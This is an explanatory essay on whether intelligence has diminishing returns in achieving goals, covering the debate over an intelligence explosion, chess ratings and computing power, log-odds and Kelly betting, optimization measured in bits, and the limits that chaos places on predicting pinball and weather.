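# Diminishing Returns to Intelligence in Achieving Goals

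## What does it mean for intelligence to have diminishing returns?

Intelligence has diminishing returns if each further increase in an agent's intelligence helps it reach its goals less than the previous increase did. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions to achieve an aim, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists see the same pattern in production, where a farmer who keeps adding fertiliser to one field gets a smaller extra harvest from each sack. A mind far cleverer than any human might achieve little more than a clever human does if returns fall off quickly, or a great deal more if they fall off slowly.

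Suppose someone must choose the date of an outdoor wedding three weeks ahead, in a place where it rains on four days in ten in early summer but only two days in ten in the last week of June. A planner who thinks of checking the weather records can raise the chance of a dry day from 60 to 80 per cent. Hiring the best meteorologist in the world would not raise it further, because the atmosphere is chaotic, and small errors in today's measurements grow until a forecast for a particular day three weeks off is no better than the long-run average. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* presents chaos theory as rigorous proof that some predictions have limits of this kind.

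The marginal return to intelligence is the extra success an agent gains from one more unit of intelligence when everything else stays the same. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also uses the phrase. The planner's marginal return started high and then fell to zero. The ceiling is the highest chance of success that any agent could reach with the information and means available, which here is 80 per cent. Headroom is the distance between the ceiling and the best human performance. Here it is zero, because a careful person with the records can already reach 80 per cent.

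How much intelligence can help with a task depends on how the task is described. Forecasting the weather on 27 June has a low ceiling, but giving forty guests a dry afternoon has a much higher one, because the planner could also put up a tent or get permission to choose the date three days beforehand. Money and permission are complementary factors, meaning things that intelligence needs in order to have an effect. A brilliant planner with no budget can think of the tent but can't get one. A budget raises the ceiling, and may also let the planner find options that nobody else had considered. The same ambiguity affects noughts and crosses. A perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that this ceiling holds only while the player can't act outside the game, for instance by paying a bystander to punch the opponent.

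Time is often the scarce input that limits the returns to intelligence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make progress by testing hypotheses, where each test takes a fixed time regardless of the agent's intelligence. The model defines intelligence as the probability, β, that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If one hypothesis in ten is good, an agent with β = 0.1 picks a good one 19 per cent of the time, an agent with β = 0.9 does so 91 per cent of the time, and a perfect agent always does. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore makes progress nearly five times faster, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 makes progress only about 10 per cent faster. In the full simulations, this last step sped up progress by a factor of only 1.02 to 1.12. The perfect agent needed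 902 units of time in a setting where each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 where each took one. Much of this follows from the model's assumptions that β cannot exceed 1 and that greater intelligence does not let an agent skip a test by reasoning out the answer or learn more from each test.

### What counts as more intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to predict the effects of actions and to find actions that reach a goal, across many kinds of task. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives a similar definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition it is slightly odd to ask whether intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals, because an agent that did no better on average would not count as more intelligent. But it makes sense to ask whether intelligence helps with a particular goal or kind of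 goal, because an agent can improve its average over all tasks without improving at that one.

Having more intelligence is also different from having more minds. In a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith expects large gains from AI, partly because firms can run as many copies as they have computers for, and partly because computers can take in far more data than people can. He thinks these gains would arrive even if no machine ever became much better than a clever person at the things people do well. The distinction isn't sharp, since an agent that can consider more data at once will often predict better, but copies and speed belong mostly with the complementary factors.

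### Why the shape of the returns matters

Better predictions and plans usually help an agent get what it wants, whether that is making money, curing a disease or winning a game. So almost any capable agent has a reason to make itself smarter, and if it succeeds it may be better placed to do so again. Diminishing returns are the main reason to doubt how strong this incentive is. They need not eliminate it, because small gains still help, but self-improvement uses time and resources that the agent could spend pursuing its goal directly.

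People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns may mean different things. One possibility is that the returns keep shrinking but never reach zero. The standard example is the logarithm, $\ln x$, where $x$ is the amount of intelligence on some scale. One more unit adds roughly $1/x$, and every doubling adds 0.69, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in computing, where exponential improvements in hardware gave only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022. That is 25 doublings, which on a logarithmic curve give 25 equal gains. Hardware is only an input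 to intelligence, so these figures illustrate the curve but don't measure the returns to intelligence itself.

Another possibility is that the returns approach a ceiling, as the curve $1 - e^{-x}$ approaches 1. An agent has 63 per cent of the maximum at $x = 1$, 95 per cent at $x = 3$, and more than 99 per cent at $x = 5$. Even unlimited intelligence would give an agent at $x = 3$ only five more percentage points. Over a short stretch, this curve looks much like one that flattens without a ceiling, so a record of shrinking gains is weak evidence that a ceiling exists. The choice of scale can also mislead. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the curve with a ceiling becomes almost a straight line.

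The claim may also be that the returns are too small to justify their cost. This depends on the price of intelligence, so it can be true on any curve, even a straight line. Suppose an agent values each unit of success at $V$ and pays $c$ for each unit of intelligence. It should buy intelligence until the next unit is worth exactly $c$, which happens at $x = V/c$ on the logarithmic curve and at $x = \ln(V/c)$ on the curve with a ceiling. If $V$ is a thousand times $c$, the agent should buy 1,000 units on the logarithmic curve and about 7 on the other. If success becomes a thousand times more valuable, those amounts rise to a million and about 14. High stakes can therefore justify enormous spending on intelligence if the returns never stop, but little extra spending if there is a ceiling.

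### Walsh, Yampolskiy and the shrinking steps

A short exchange between two computer scientists shows how easily the first two shapes run together. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, set out several arguments against the "technological singularity", by which he meant a point after which machines redesign themselves and their intelligence grows exponentially. He did not doubt that AI would surpass human beings, and expected it to do so within 30 or 40 years. His doubt concerned the runaway. An AI might improve itself without end and still stay below a fixed level, he argued, if each improvement were half the size of the one before. Starting from 1, such a system reaches

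$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

and never gets past double its original intelligence.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered with the series $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$, whose terms also keep shrinking but whose sum grows beyond any bound. The sum is unbounded because the terms after $1/2$ can be split into groups that each add more than a half: $1/3 + 1/4$, then the next four terms, then the next eight, and so on. Yampolskiy is right that shrinking steps do not imply a ceiling. Whether there is one depends on how fast the steps shrink. Walsh's series is a stepwise version of the curve $1 - e^{-x}$, while Yampolskiy's is a stepwise logarithm, since its first $n$ terms add up to roughly $\ln n + 0.58$.

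Yampolskiy's series has no upper bound, but it grows very slowly. Its first million terms add up to about 14.4, and the sum passes 100 only after some $1.5 \times 10^{43}$ terms. At one improvement per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. To get there in a realistic time, a system would have to make improvements ever faster, or the improvements would have to stop shrinking. Yampolskiy says this is possible, because a system that improves may also get better at finding improvements, but he gives no evidence that it would happen.

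Walsh had little evidence for the halving either. He relied on the general experience that AI systems improve quickly at first and then stall, a pattern that later progress has not supported. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite accelerating gains across many machine-learning benchmarks. However, the computation used for the largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year over the same period, so those gains do not show how much improvement a fixed amount of extra effort produces.

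Both men were arguing about how hard it is to make an intelligent system more intelligent. The subject here is what an agent gains from the extra intelligence, which is a separate question. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives a biological example of why intelligence may be hard to increase. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks that adding brain cells probably meets diminishing returns, partly because of the energy they need. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but burns 20 per cent of the calories the body uses at rest. Research can get harder in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

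Neither figure measures how useful a bigger brain or a better chip would be to the agent that has it. Extra intelligence might take enormous resources to produce and help greatly with everything the agent does, or take almost none and have no further use. The resources it takes and how much it helps are linked in one way, because designing a better mind is itself a task that extra intelligence may help with a lot or only a little. Walsh thought it might help only a little. His "meta-intelligence" argument is that skill at a task differs from skill at improving one's skill. Programs that got better at recognising speech did not, as a result, get better at redesigning the algorithms that had trained them.

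### Where the limits might come from

Genewein and colleagues examine the transition from AGI, a machine about as intelligent as the median person, to ASI, one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. They expect no plateau near the human level, at least for large collectives of AIs, but they say ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list the limits it would face.

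| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal outruns light, erasing information costs energy, and a finite space with finite energy holds finite information |
| Real time | Weather, living things and economies run at their own pace, and experiments on them must wait unless a simulation is precise enough |
| Physical manipulation | Building takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically out of reach |
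| Ignorance, observation and control | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement limit both prediction and control |
| Computational complexity | Some problems demand more computing steps than anyone can supply, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, and some mathematical questions have no proof either way within a given set of axioms |

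Chaos, noise and scarce data all belong to the category of ignorance, observation and control. Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from the list which concrete feats are impossible. Their examples of feats it leaves open are "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate. One reason is that the limits in the row on complexity often concern the worst case, while approximate methods often do well in practice with far less computation. A real limit weakens the case for becoming smarter only if it is close to what people can already do. Walsh saw no reason to think that human intelligence is near the limits, and hardly more reason to think that the limits are far above it. Yampolskiy replied that they may be too distant to matter in practice.

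On one view, there is little room for more intelligence to improve results in most fields people care about. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted by Noahpinion, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in tasks such as forecasting elections, trained people are already close to the irreducible error, which no method can remove with the data that can be obtained.

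The opposite view is that humans are nowhere near the ceiling. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports this with the example of Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, adds the idea of a *rich domain*, a field whose possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for us to search and whose known rules don't let us easily rule outcomes out. He considers the real world the richest domain of all.

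## On what scale should the gains from intelligence be measured?

Suppose an agent raises its chance of success at some task from 50 to 90 per cent, then to 99, then to 99.9. Its gains shrink from 40 percentage points to 9 to 0.9, so they seem to level off. But its failure rate falls from one in two to one in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and on a logarithmic scale that decline does not slow.

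Log-odds, or $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$ for a chance of success $p$, capture this steady progress.

| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | | |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 9 | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The last two columns describe the same agent, so saying that returns have flattened means little without a scale. Lizka Vaintrob similarly argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that speed-ups and turning points in plots of test scores over time mean little unless the scores have natural units.

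### Felten's chess argument

Chess offers one of the longest records of machines getting better at a task, and its rating system is a log-odds scale. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it to predict results. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent, and a lead of 800 gives 99 per cent. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so 100 points are always worth about 0.58 in log-odds. Ratings come from results alone. As *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, a player's rating changes after each game by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score and $K$ is typically between 16 for masters and 32 for weak players. With $K$ at 32, beating someone rated 400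 points higher earns 29 points, and beating someone rated 400 points lower earns 3.

In January 2018, in a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten used these ratings to argue that AI faces diminishing returns. The ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computer speed and algorithmic efficiency had grown exponentially. Felten found it plausible that designing better machines would follow the same pattern. If a machine's rate of self-improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time $T$ would grow roughly as $T \log T$, barely faster than a straight line. There would be no "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines quickly designs a much better one.

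The chess data support his premise. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. Computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. Programs with more computing power also tended to be newer and better written, so some of the gain may belong to the software. But the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had estimated a similar gain of 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a conversion for the program Stockfish that implies a gain of about 330 points per tenfold increase.

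Some of Felten's readers replied that an Elo rating is already a logarithm. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by four. Each doubling adds about 73 points, or 0.42 in log-odds, however strong the program already is. Felten answered in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) with another scale, ExpElo, which is the exponential of the Elo rating. Both scales give the same predictions, but progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in ExpElo. Any measure that rises linearly can be made exponential in the same way. He still thought Elo was the more natural choice, because chess officials had adopted it and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

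Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the opposite view in a comment on Jacob Hilton's post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. He pictures each player putting tickets into a hat, and a random draw of one ticket decides the winner. A player with twice as many tickets as the opponent wins two games in three. Ord regards the number of tickets as the natural measure of strength, and the logarithm in Elo's system as a convention added later.

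Neither man's preference settles whether the returns diminish. Officials chose the width of a rating class because it was convenient for sorting human players, and tickets are useful for predicting games, but neither measures what an extra win is worth. Chess still has diminishing returns on the ticket scale, though they are less steep. If ten times the computing power gives four times the tickets, a program's tickets grow roughly as the 0.6th power of its computing power, so each extra processor adds fewer tickets than the one before. Andy Jones found in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that in the board game Hex, ten times the training computation was worth about 500 points, which multiplies the odds by nearly 18. Hex therefore has increasing returns on the ticket scale, unlike chess, although in both games the rating rises by a constant amount with each doubling of computing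 power.

### One prize, long chains and repeated bets

The right scale depends on what the agent gets for succeeding. If it has one attempt at a fixed prize, the right scale is the probability of success. Suppose a chess program plays one game for £100 against an equally strong opponent and receives the money in proportion to its score. Its expected winnings are £50. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, ten times the computing power raises them to £80, a hundred times to £94 and a thousand times to £98.50. The log-odds rise by the same amount each time, but the expected winnings rise by £30, then £14, then £4.50.

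Felten makes the same point about tasks such as image recognition in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. If each right answer is worth a fixed amount more than a wrong one, a machine adds no value until it makes fewer errors than people do. After that its value rises quickly and then levels off. If people get 5 per cent of answers wrong and a right answer is worth £100 more than a wrong one, a machine that makes half as many errors earns an extra £2.50 per decision, and a perfect machine only £5. Felten concedes that the model leaves out some effects, since a better answer to one task may help with others, and people may use an improved service more. The fixed amount can also be very large. If £1 billion depends on one attempt, raising the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent is worth £9 million.

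Long chains of steps are different, because a single failure can ruin the whole task. An agent that succeeds at each step with probability $p$ completes $n$ independent steps with probability $p^n$. At 99 per cent per step, it completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it does so 90 per cent of the time. Going from 50 to 90 per cent per step adds almost nothing, because an agent at 90 per cent completes the 100 steps only about 3 times in 100,000. The longest chain that an agent has an even chance of finishing is about 7 steps at 90 per cent, 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. Each further increase of about 2.3 in the log-odds of success per step makes this chain about ten times as long.

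There is some evidence that AI systems behave like this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human explained AI agents' results well on a set of research-engineering tasks. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. However, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls during a task, so agents do better on very long tasks than the simple chain predicts. Agents can also recover from small mistakes, which the chain doesn't allow.

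Hilton's post offers another model, in which long tasks are hard because they are more likely to contain one very difficult step. The agent and the task each draw random numbers, more of them for a stronger agent or a longer task, and the agent succeeds if it draws the highest number. Its odds of success are the ratio of its number of draws to the task's. Doubling the agent's strength therefore doubles its odds on a task of any length, which makes log-odds the exact scale in this model rather than a good approximation. The model also predicts that log-odds fall by one unit for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of task length. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, which is close for such a simple model.

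Consistency can matter even on very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 544 prompts that most people can handle, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Some drop was inevitable, since four independent answers, each with a 97 per cent chance of being right, would all be right only 89 per cent of the time.

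The more demanding measure also separated models that had looked alike. Across 12 representative models, scores ranged only from 98.5 to 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough, but from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent when every try had to succeed. Kelly and colleagues chose only questions that at least one of five AI models had got wrong, so these figures probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, than with text and symbols.

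The choice of scale also affects how far the most powerful AI systems will stay ahead of cheaper ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and measures how often it is right. That rate can't go above 100 per cent, so she benefits less from an expensive model as cheap ones improve. The other measures the longest task the AI can complete with a tolerable error rate, and she keeps benefiting from larger models. The paper also considers two developers who benefit from the same advances in hardware and algorithms, one whose spending on computation grows exponentially and one whose spending stays constant. It proves that the gap between their models eventually closes on any bounded measure, but that on many unbounded measures it never does.

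They also estimate how much training computation it takes to move along the log scale. In their simplified model, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much. At that rate, cutting errors tenfold would take about three million times as much, unless better algorithms or data reduced the requirement. The steps are equal in log-odds, but a developer may not have the resources to take many of them.

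Repeated bets reward small improvements even more strongly. Imagine a gambler who can bet again and again at even odds and wins 51 per cent of the time. A rule due to John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, gives the fraction of wealth to stake each time for the fastest long-run growth. At even odds it is $f = 2p - 1$, or 2 per cent here. The average growth in the logarithm of wealth per bet is

$$g = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f) \approx 0.0002$$

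which over 10,000 bets adds up to 2. Typical wealth, meaning the median outcome, therefore grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A gambler who wins half the time has nothing to gain, while one who wins 52 per cent of the time typically multiplies her money by about 3,000, and one who wins 53 per cent by about 66 million. Those three extra percentage points move the log-odds by just 0.12. For small edges the growth rate is about $2(p - \tfrac12)^2$, so doubling the edge quadruples the growth rate, and the growth then compounds.

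Results vary widely around the typical one. At 51 per cent, the gambler still has about a one in six chance of ending up with less than she started with, and a few very lucky runs pull the average over all possible runs up to a factor of about 55. She also needs someone to take 10,000 bets at the same odds, with stakes that grow with her wealth. A bookmaker who kept losing would offer worse odds or stop accepting her bets. So compounding can make slightly better judgement extremely valuable, but only while the opportunity lasts.

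### When log-odds flatten too

Changing the scale doesn't remove a true ceiling. Suppose an agent fails 10 per cent of the time, and a fifth of those failures are pure chance. The agent can never succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. As it repeatedly halves its avoidable failures, its success rate rises from 90 to 94, 96, 97 and 97.5 per cent. The log-odds rise from 2.2 to 2.8, 3.2, 3.5 and 3.7, and they can never pass 3.9. Without the chance failures, each halving would add about 0.7. The curve $1 - e^{-x}$ looks almost straight in log-odds only because it approaches certain success, where log-odds are infinite. If the ceiling is below certainty, the curve flattens on both scales. Irreducible error in predictions about people's lives sets a ceiling of this kind.

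Chance limits success much more when a goal requires many steps in a row. If pure chance ruins 2 per cent of attempts at each step, even a perfect agent completes 100 steps only 13 per cent of the time, unless it finds a way to retry failed steps or take fewer steps.

Jones's Hex experiments show that ratings themselves can reach a ceiling. He trained agents on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide. Their ratings barely rose above random play until the training computation reached a certain level, then climbed by about 500 points for each tenfold increase, and stopped climbing once the agents played perfectly. The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each one-cell increase in board width. A larger board therefore leaves more room for improvement before ratings reach their limit.

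Chess must have a limit too, and Felten thought programs were close to it. He considered a player who chooses a worse move 1 per cent of the time against an opponent who never makes a mistake. If a game lasts 50 moves, she plays perfectly in about half her games. Those games are draws at worst, so she scores at least 25 per cent, which puts her no more than about 200 rating points below perfection. Felten cited statistical research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3600. The best program on Felten's graph was around 3400, and AlphaZero, a new program from Google DeepMind, might have been around 3500. With ratings rising by about 50 points a year, he expected progress to level off within a few years.

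By July 2021 the best program, Stockfish, had reached 3547 according to Thompson and colleagues, a gain of about 40 points a year since Felten's figure. Progress had slowed but not stopped, though ratings from different sources aren't exactly comparable. Even at the limit, a program that could only draw from the usual starting position might still gain from extra skill in a handicap match. Felten's argument about a ceiling is stronger than the one about linear progress, because perfect play limits both Elo and ExpElo. But it depends on the rules of chess, which fix the possible moves and the value of every result, so we can infer little from it about how close the ceiling is in other fields.

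### Optimization in bits

Many goals have no clear line between success and failure. A company can make more or less money, and a treatment can work better or worse. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a measure for such cases. Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best by the agent's preferences, and find the share of them that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Then

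$$\text{optimization in bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{share}}$$

An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits, and one in the top trillionth scores about 40. An agent that picked outcomes at random and kept the best would gain about one bit each time it doubled the number of tries, so its score would grow as the logarithm of its effort. Chess ratings grow with computing power in much the same way.

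The number of bits depends on what counts as random. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, the baseline can be what the agent believes would happen if it did nothing, so an outcome that was likely anyway earns few bits. The bits also don't account for the resources the agent used. A rich agent may reach a rare outcome by paying for it, and Yudkowsky does not equate bits with intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimization across many domains.

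The measure also leaves out how much the agent values the rarer outcome. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch, equally likely to be in either position, decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. An agent that sets it correctly has achieved one bit, while someone who picks the prettiest of a million almost identical pebbles has achieved about 20. The number of bits depends on how the agent ranks the outcomes, not on how much better one is than another, so it can't distinguish a huge improvement from a trivial one. Yudkowsky says that judging how well optimized a plan is requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it.

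Whether extra bits bring diminishing returns therefore depends on how the values of outcomes are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the first 20 bits take an agent about 4.8 standard deviations above the average outcome, and the next 20 add only about 2.3 more. But if the value doubles each time the share of outcomes at least as good halves, the second 20 bits multiply it by about a million, just as the first 20 did.

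## How far ahead can anyone predict a chaotic system?

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. Unlike a random system, a chaotic one may follow exact rules, so that the same start always leads to the same result. But two starts that differ by less than anyone can measure soon lead to very different results, so knowing the rules perfectly is not enough to forecast the system for long.

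The Lyapunov exponent, written $\lambda$, is the average rate at which the differences grow. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

A positive exponent means that small errors grow, and a negative one means that they die away. The predictability horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run average. A forecast reaches it when its error has grown to about the size of the system's ordinary variation, $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(T) = \Delta$ and taking logarithms gives

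$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

A forecaster who needs more accuracy can choose a smaller $\Delta$ and accept a shorter horizon. Because $\lambda$ is a property of the system, the only way to predict further ahead for a given $\Delta$ is to reduce the starting error. Each tenfold reduction adds $\ln 10/\lambda$, or about $2.3/\lambda$, to the horizon, no matter how small the error already is.

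*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) shows this with an object whose position in metres changes every second according to $x_{t+1} = x_t^2 - 1.9$. From 0.5 it jumps to −1.65, then to 0.82, and it never settles into a repeating pattern. If the starting measurement is wrong by $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, the forecast lasts 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it to 74 seconds, which is about four more seconds for each tenfold gain in precision. This implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.55 per second.

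The prediction horizon varies enormously between systems. The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is typically less than a second for chaos among neurons, according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). For the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle, it is probably at least 100,000 years, so although the mantle may well be chaotic, its chaos puts no practical limit on human plans.

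### Heninger's pinball

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts calculated how far ahead anyone could predict an idealised game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least $L = 5$ cm wide.

Suppose the line of the ball's path passes a distance $b$ from the centre of a disk. The ball hits the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$. A small aiming error $db$ changes this angle by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$, which is at least $db/R$. The ball leaves at the same angle it arrived at, so its outgoing path makes an angle of $2\theta$ with its incoming path, and two paths that differ by $db$ leave the disk at an angle of $2\,d\theta$ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least $2L\,d\theta$ apart.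 Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least $2L/R$, which is 5.

After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. An uncertainty the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the middle of the next disk might miss it. Here $\lambda$ is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 per bounce, and ten times the precision extends the prediction by about 1.4 bounces.

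| Uncertainty in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| $10^{-10}$ metres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| $10^{-17}$ metres | 21.9 |

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit of precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more exactly an object's position is known, the less certain its velocity is. But a real pinball weighs about 80 grams, and at a speed of one metre per second the principle would matter only at around $10^{-17}$ metres. A better reason for the atomic limit is that the ball and the disks are made of atoms, which never stop vibrating. The exact limit hardly affects his argument, because ten million times more precision than an atom's width would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

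He concludes that a superintelligence with better cameras and better machining might beat people at predicting the ball after 8 bounces, but would soon reach the same low ceiling. The calculation supports this, but it also shows that people can be far below the ceiling even when returns are logarithmic. A player who can place the ball to within a millimetre can foresee about two bounces, a sixth of what atomic precision would allow. Precision is also not the same as intelligence, so if each extra unit of intelligence let an agent measure ten times as precisely, its prediction horizon would grow linearly with intelligence until it reached the physical limit.

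### The weather

Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later estimates are slightly longer. By one estimate, cutting the starting errors in current forecasts tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

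According to the horizon formula, forecasters could go beyond any such limit by measuring ever more finely. This probably isn't true of the atmosphere, because it contains motions of every size and the small ones change fastest. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to show that errors could spread from the smallest motions to the largest in a finite time, however small the errors were at first. Each step up in size takes longer than the one before, so the times add up to a finite total, as in Walsh's series of shrinking steps. In a common kind of turbulence, swirls half the size last about 0.63 times as long. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread to the largest weather patterns from those half their size. The step before takes 3.2 days, the one before that takes 2, and even infinitely many steps add up to only 13.5 days.

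In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, Selz and Craig looked for this limit using ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service. They started forecasts with ten levels of error, from today's level down to a thousandth of it. Down to about a tenth, each reduction extended the forecast horizon by the same amount, as the formula predicts. Below that, smaller errors grew faster, mainly because storms amplified them, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. This levelling off is the "butterfly effect" in the strict sense. Weather therefore seems to have a limit on its horizon, whereas in simpler chaotic systems the horizon keeps growing logarithmically as the initial error shrinks.

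Machine learning has brought forecasts closer to that ceiling. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI forecasts have errors 5 to 15 per cent lower up to 15 days ahead and give up to an extra day of warning for rain. They also track tropical cyclones better, but tend to underestimate the storms' strength. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) also reports a gain of up to a day. An extra day of warning before a cyclone can save many lives, even though it lengthens the forecast horizon only modestly.

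Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, reported on a model that might forecast much further ahead. A six-week forecast would exceed the two-week limit only if it predicted the weather on particular days more accurately than the long-run average does. Predicting that a month will be warmer than usual is a different and often easier task.

Vonich and Hakim's own experiment with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, is the most direct challenge to the limit. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to shrink the error. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In 61 cases where the adjustment covered 32 days,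 forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

The adjustments relied on the very weather that GraphCast then reproduced, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. The result could still mean that better measurements would allow month-long forecasts, but only if the adjustments corrected errors in the measurements rather than errors in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather. The largest reduction in its error was 21 per cent, on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. Much of the gain was therefore specific to GraphCast.

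Selz and Craig's work also suggests that AI models may not contain the butterfly effect at all. They gave six such models disturbances a thousand times smaller than today's measurement errors. Some showed no rapid early growth, which would make the weather predictable without limit if those models were right. In the others, the growth came from numerical noise, and in two of them it vanished on a different kind of processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also reproduced the early growth of small errors poorly. A starting state that works for 30 days in a model without this growth is therefore weak evidence about the real atmosphere.

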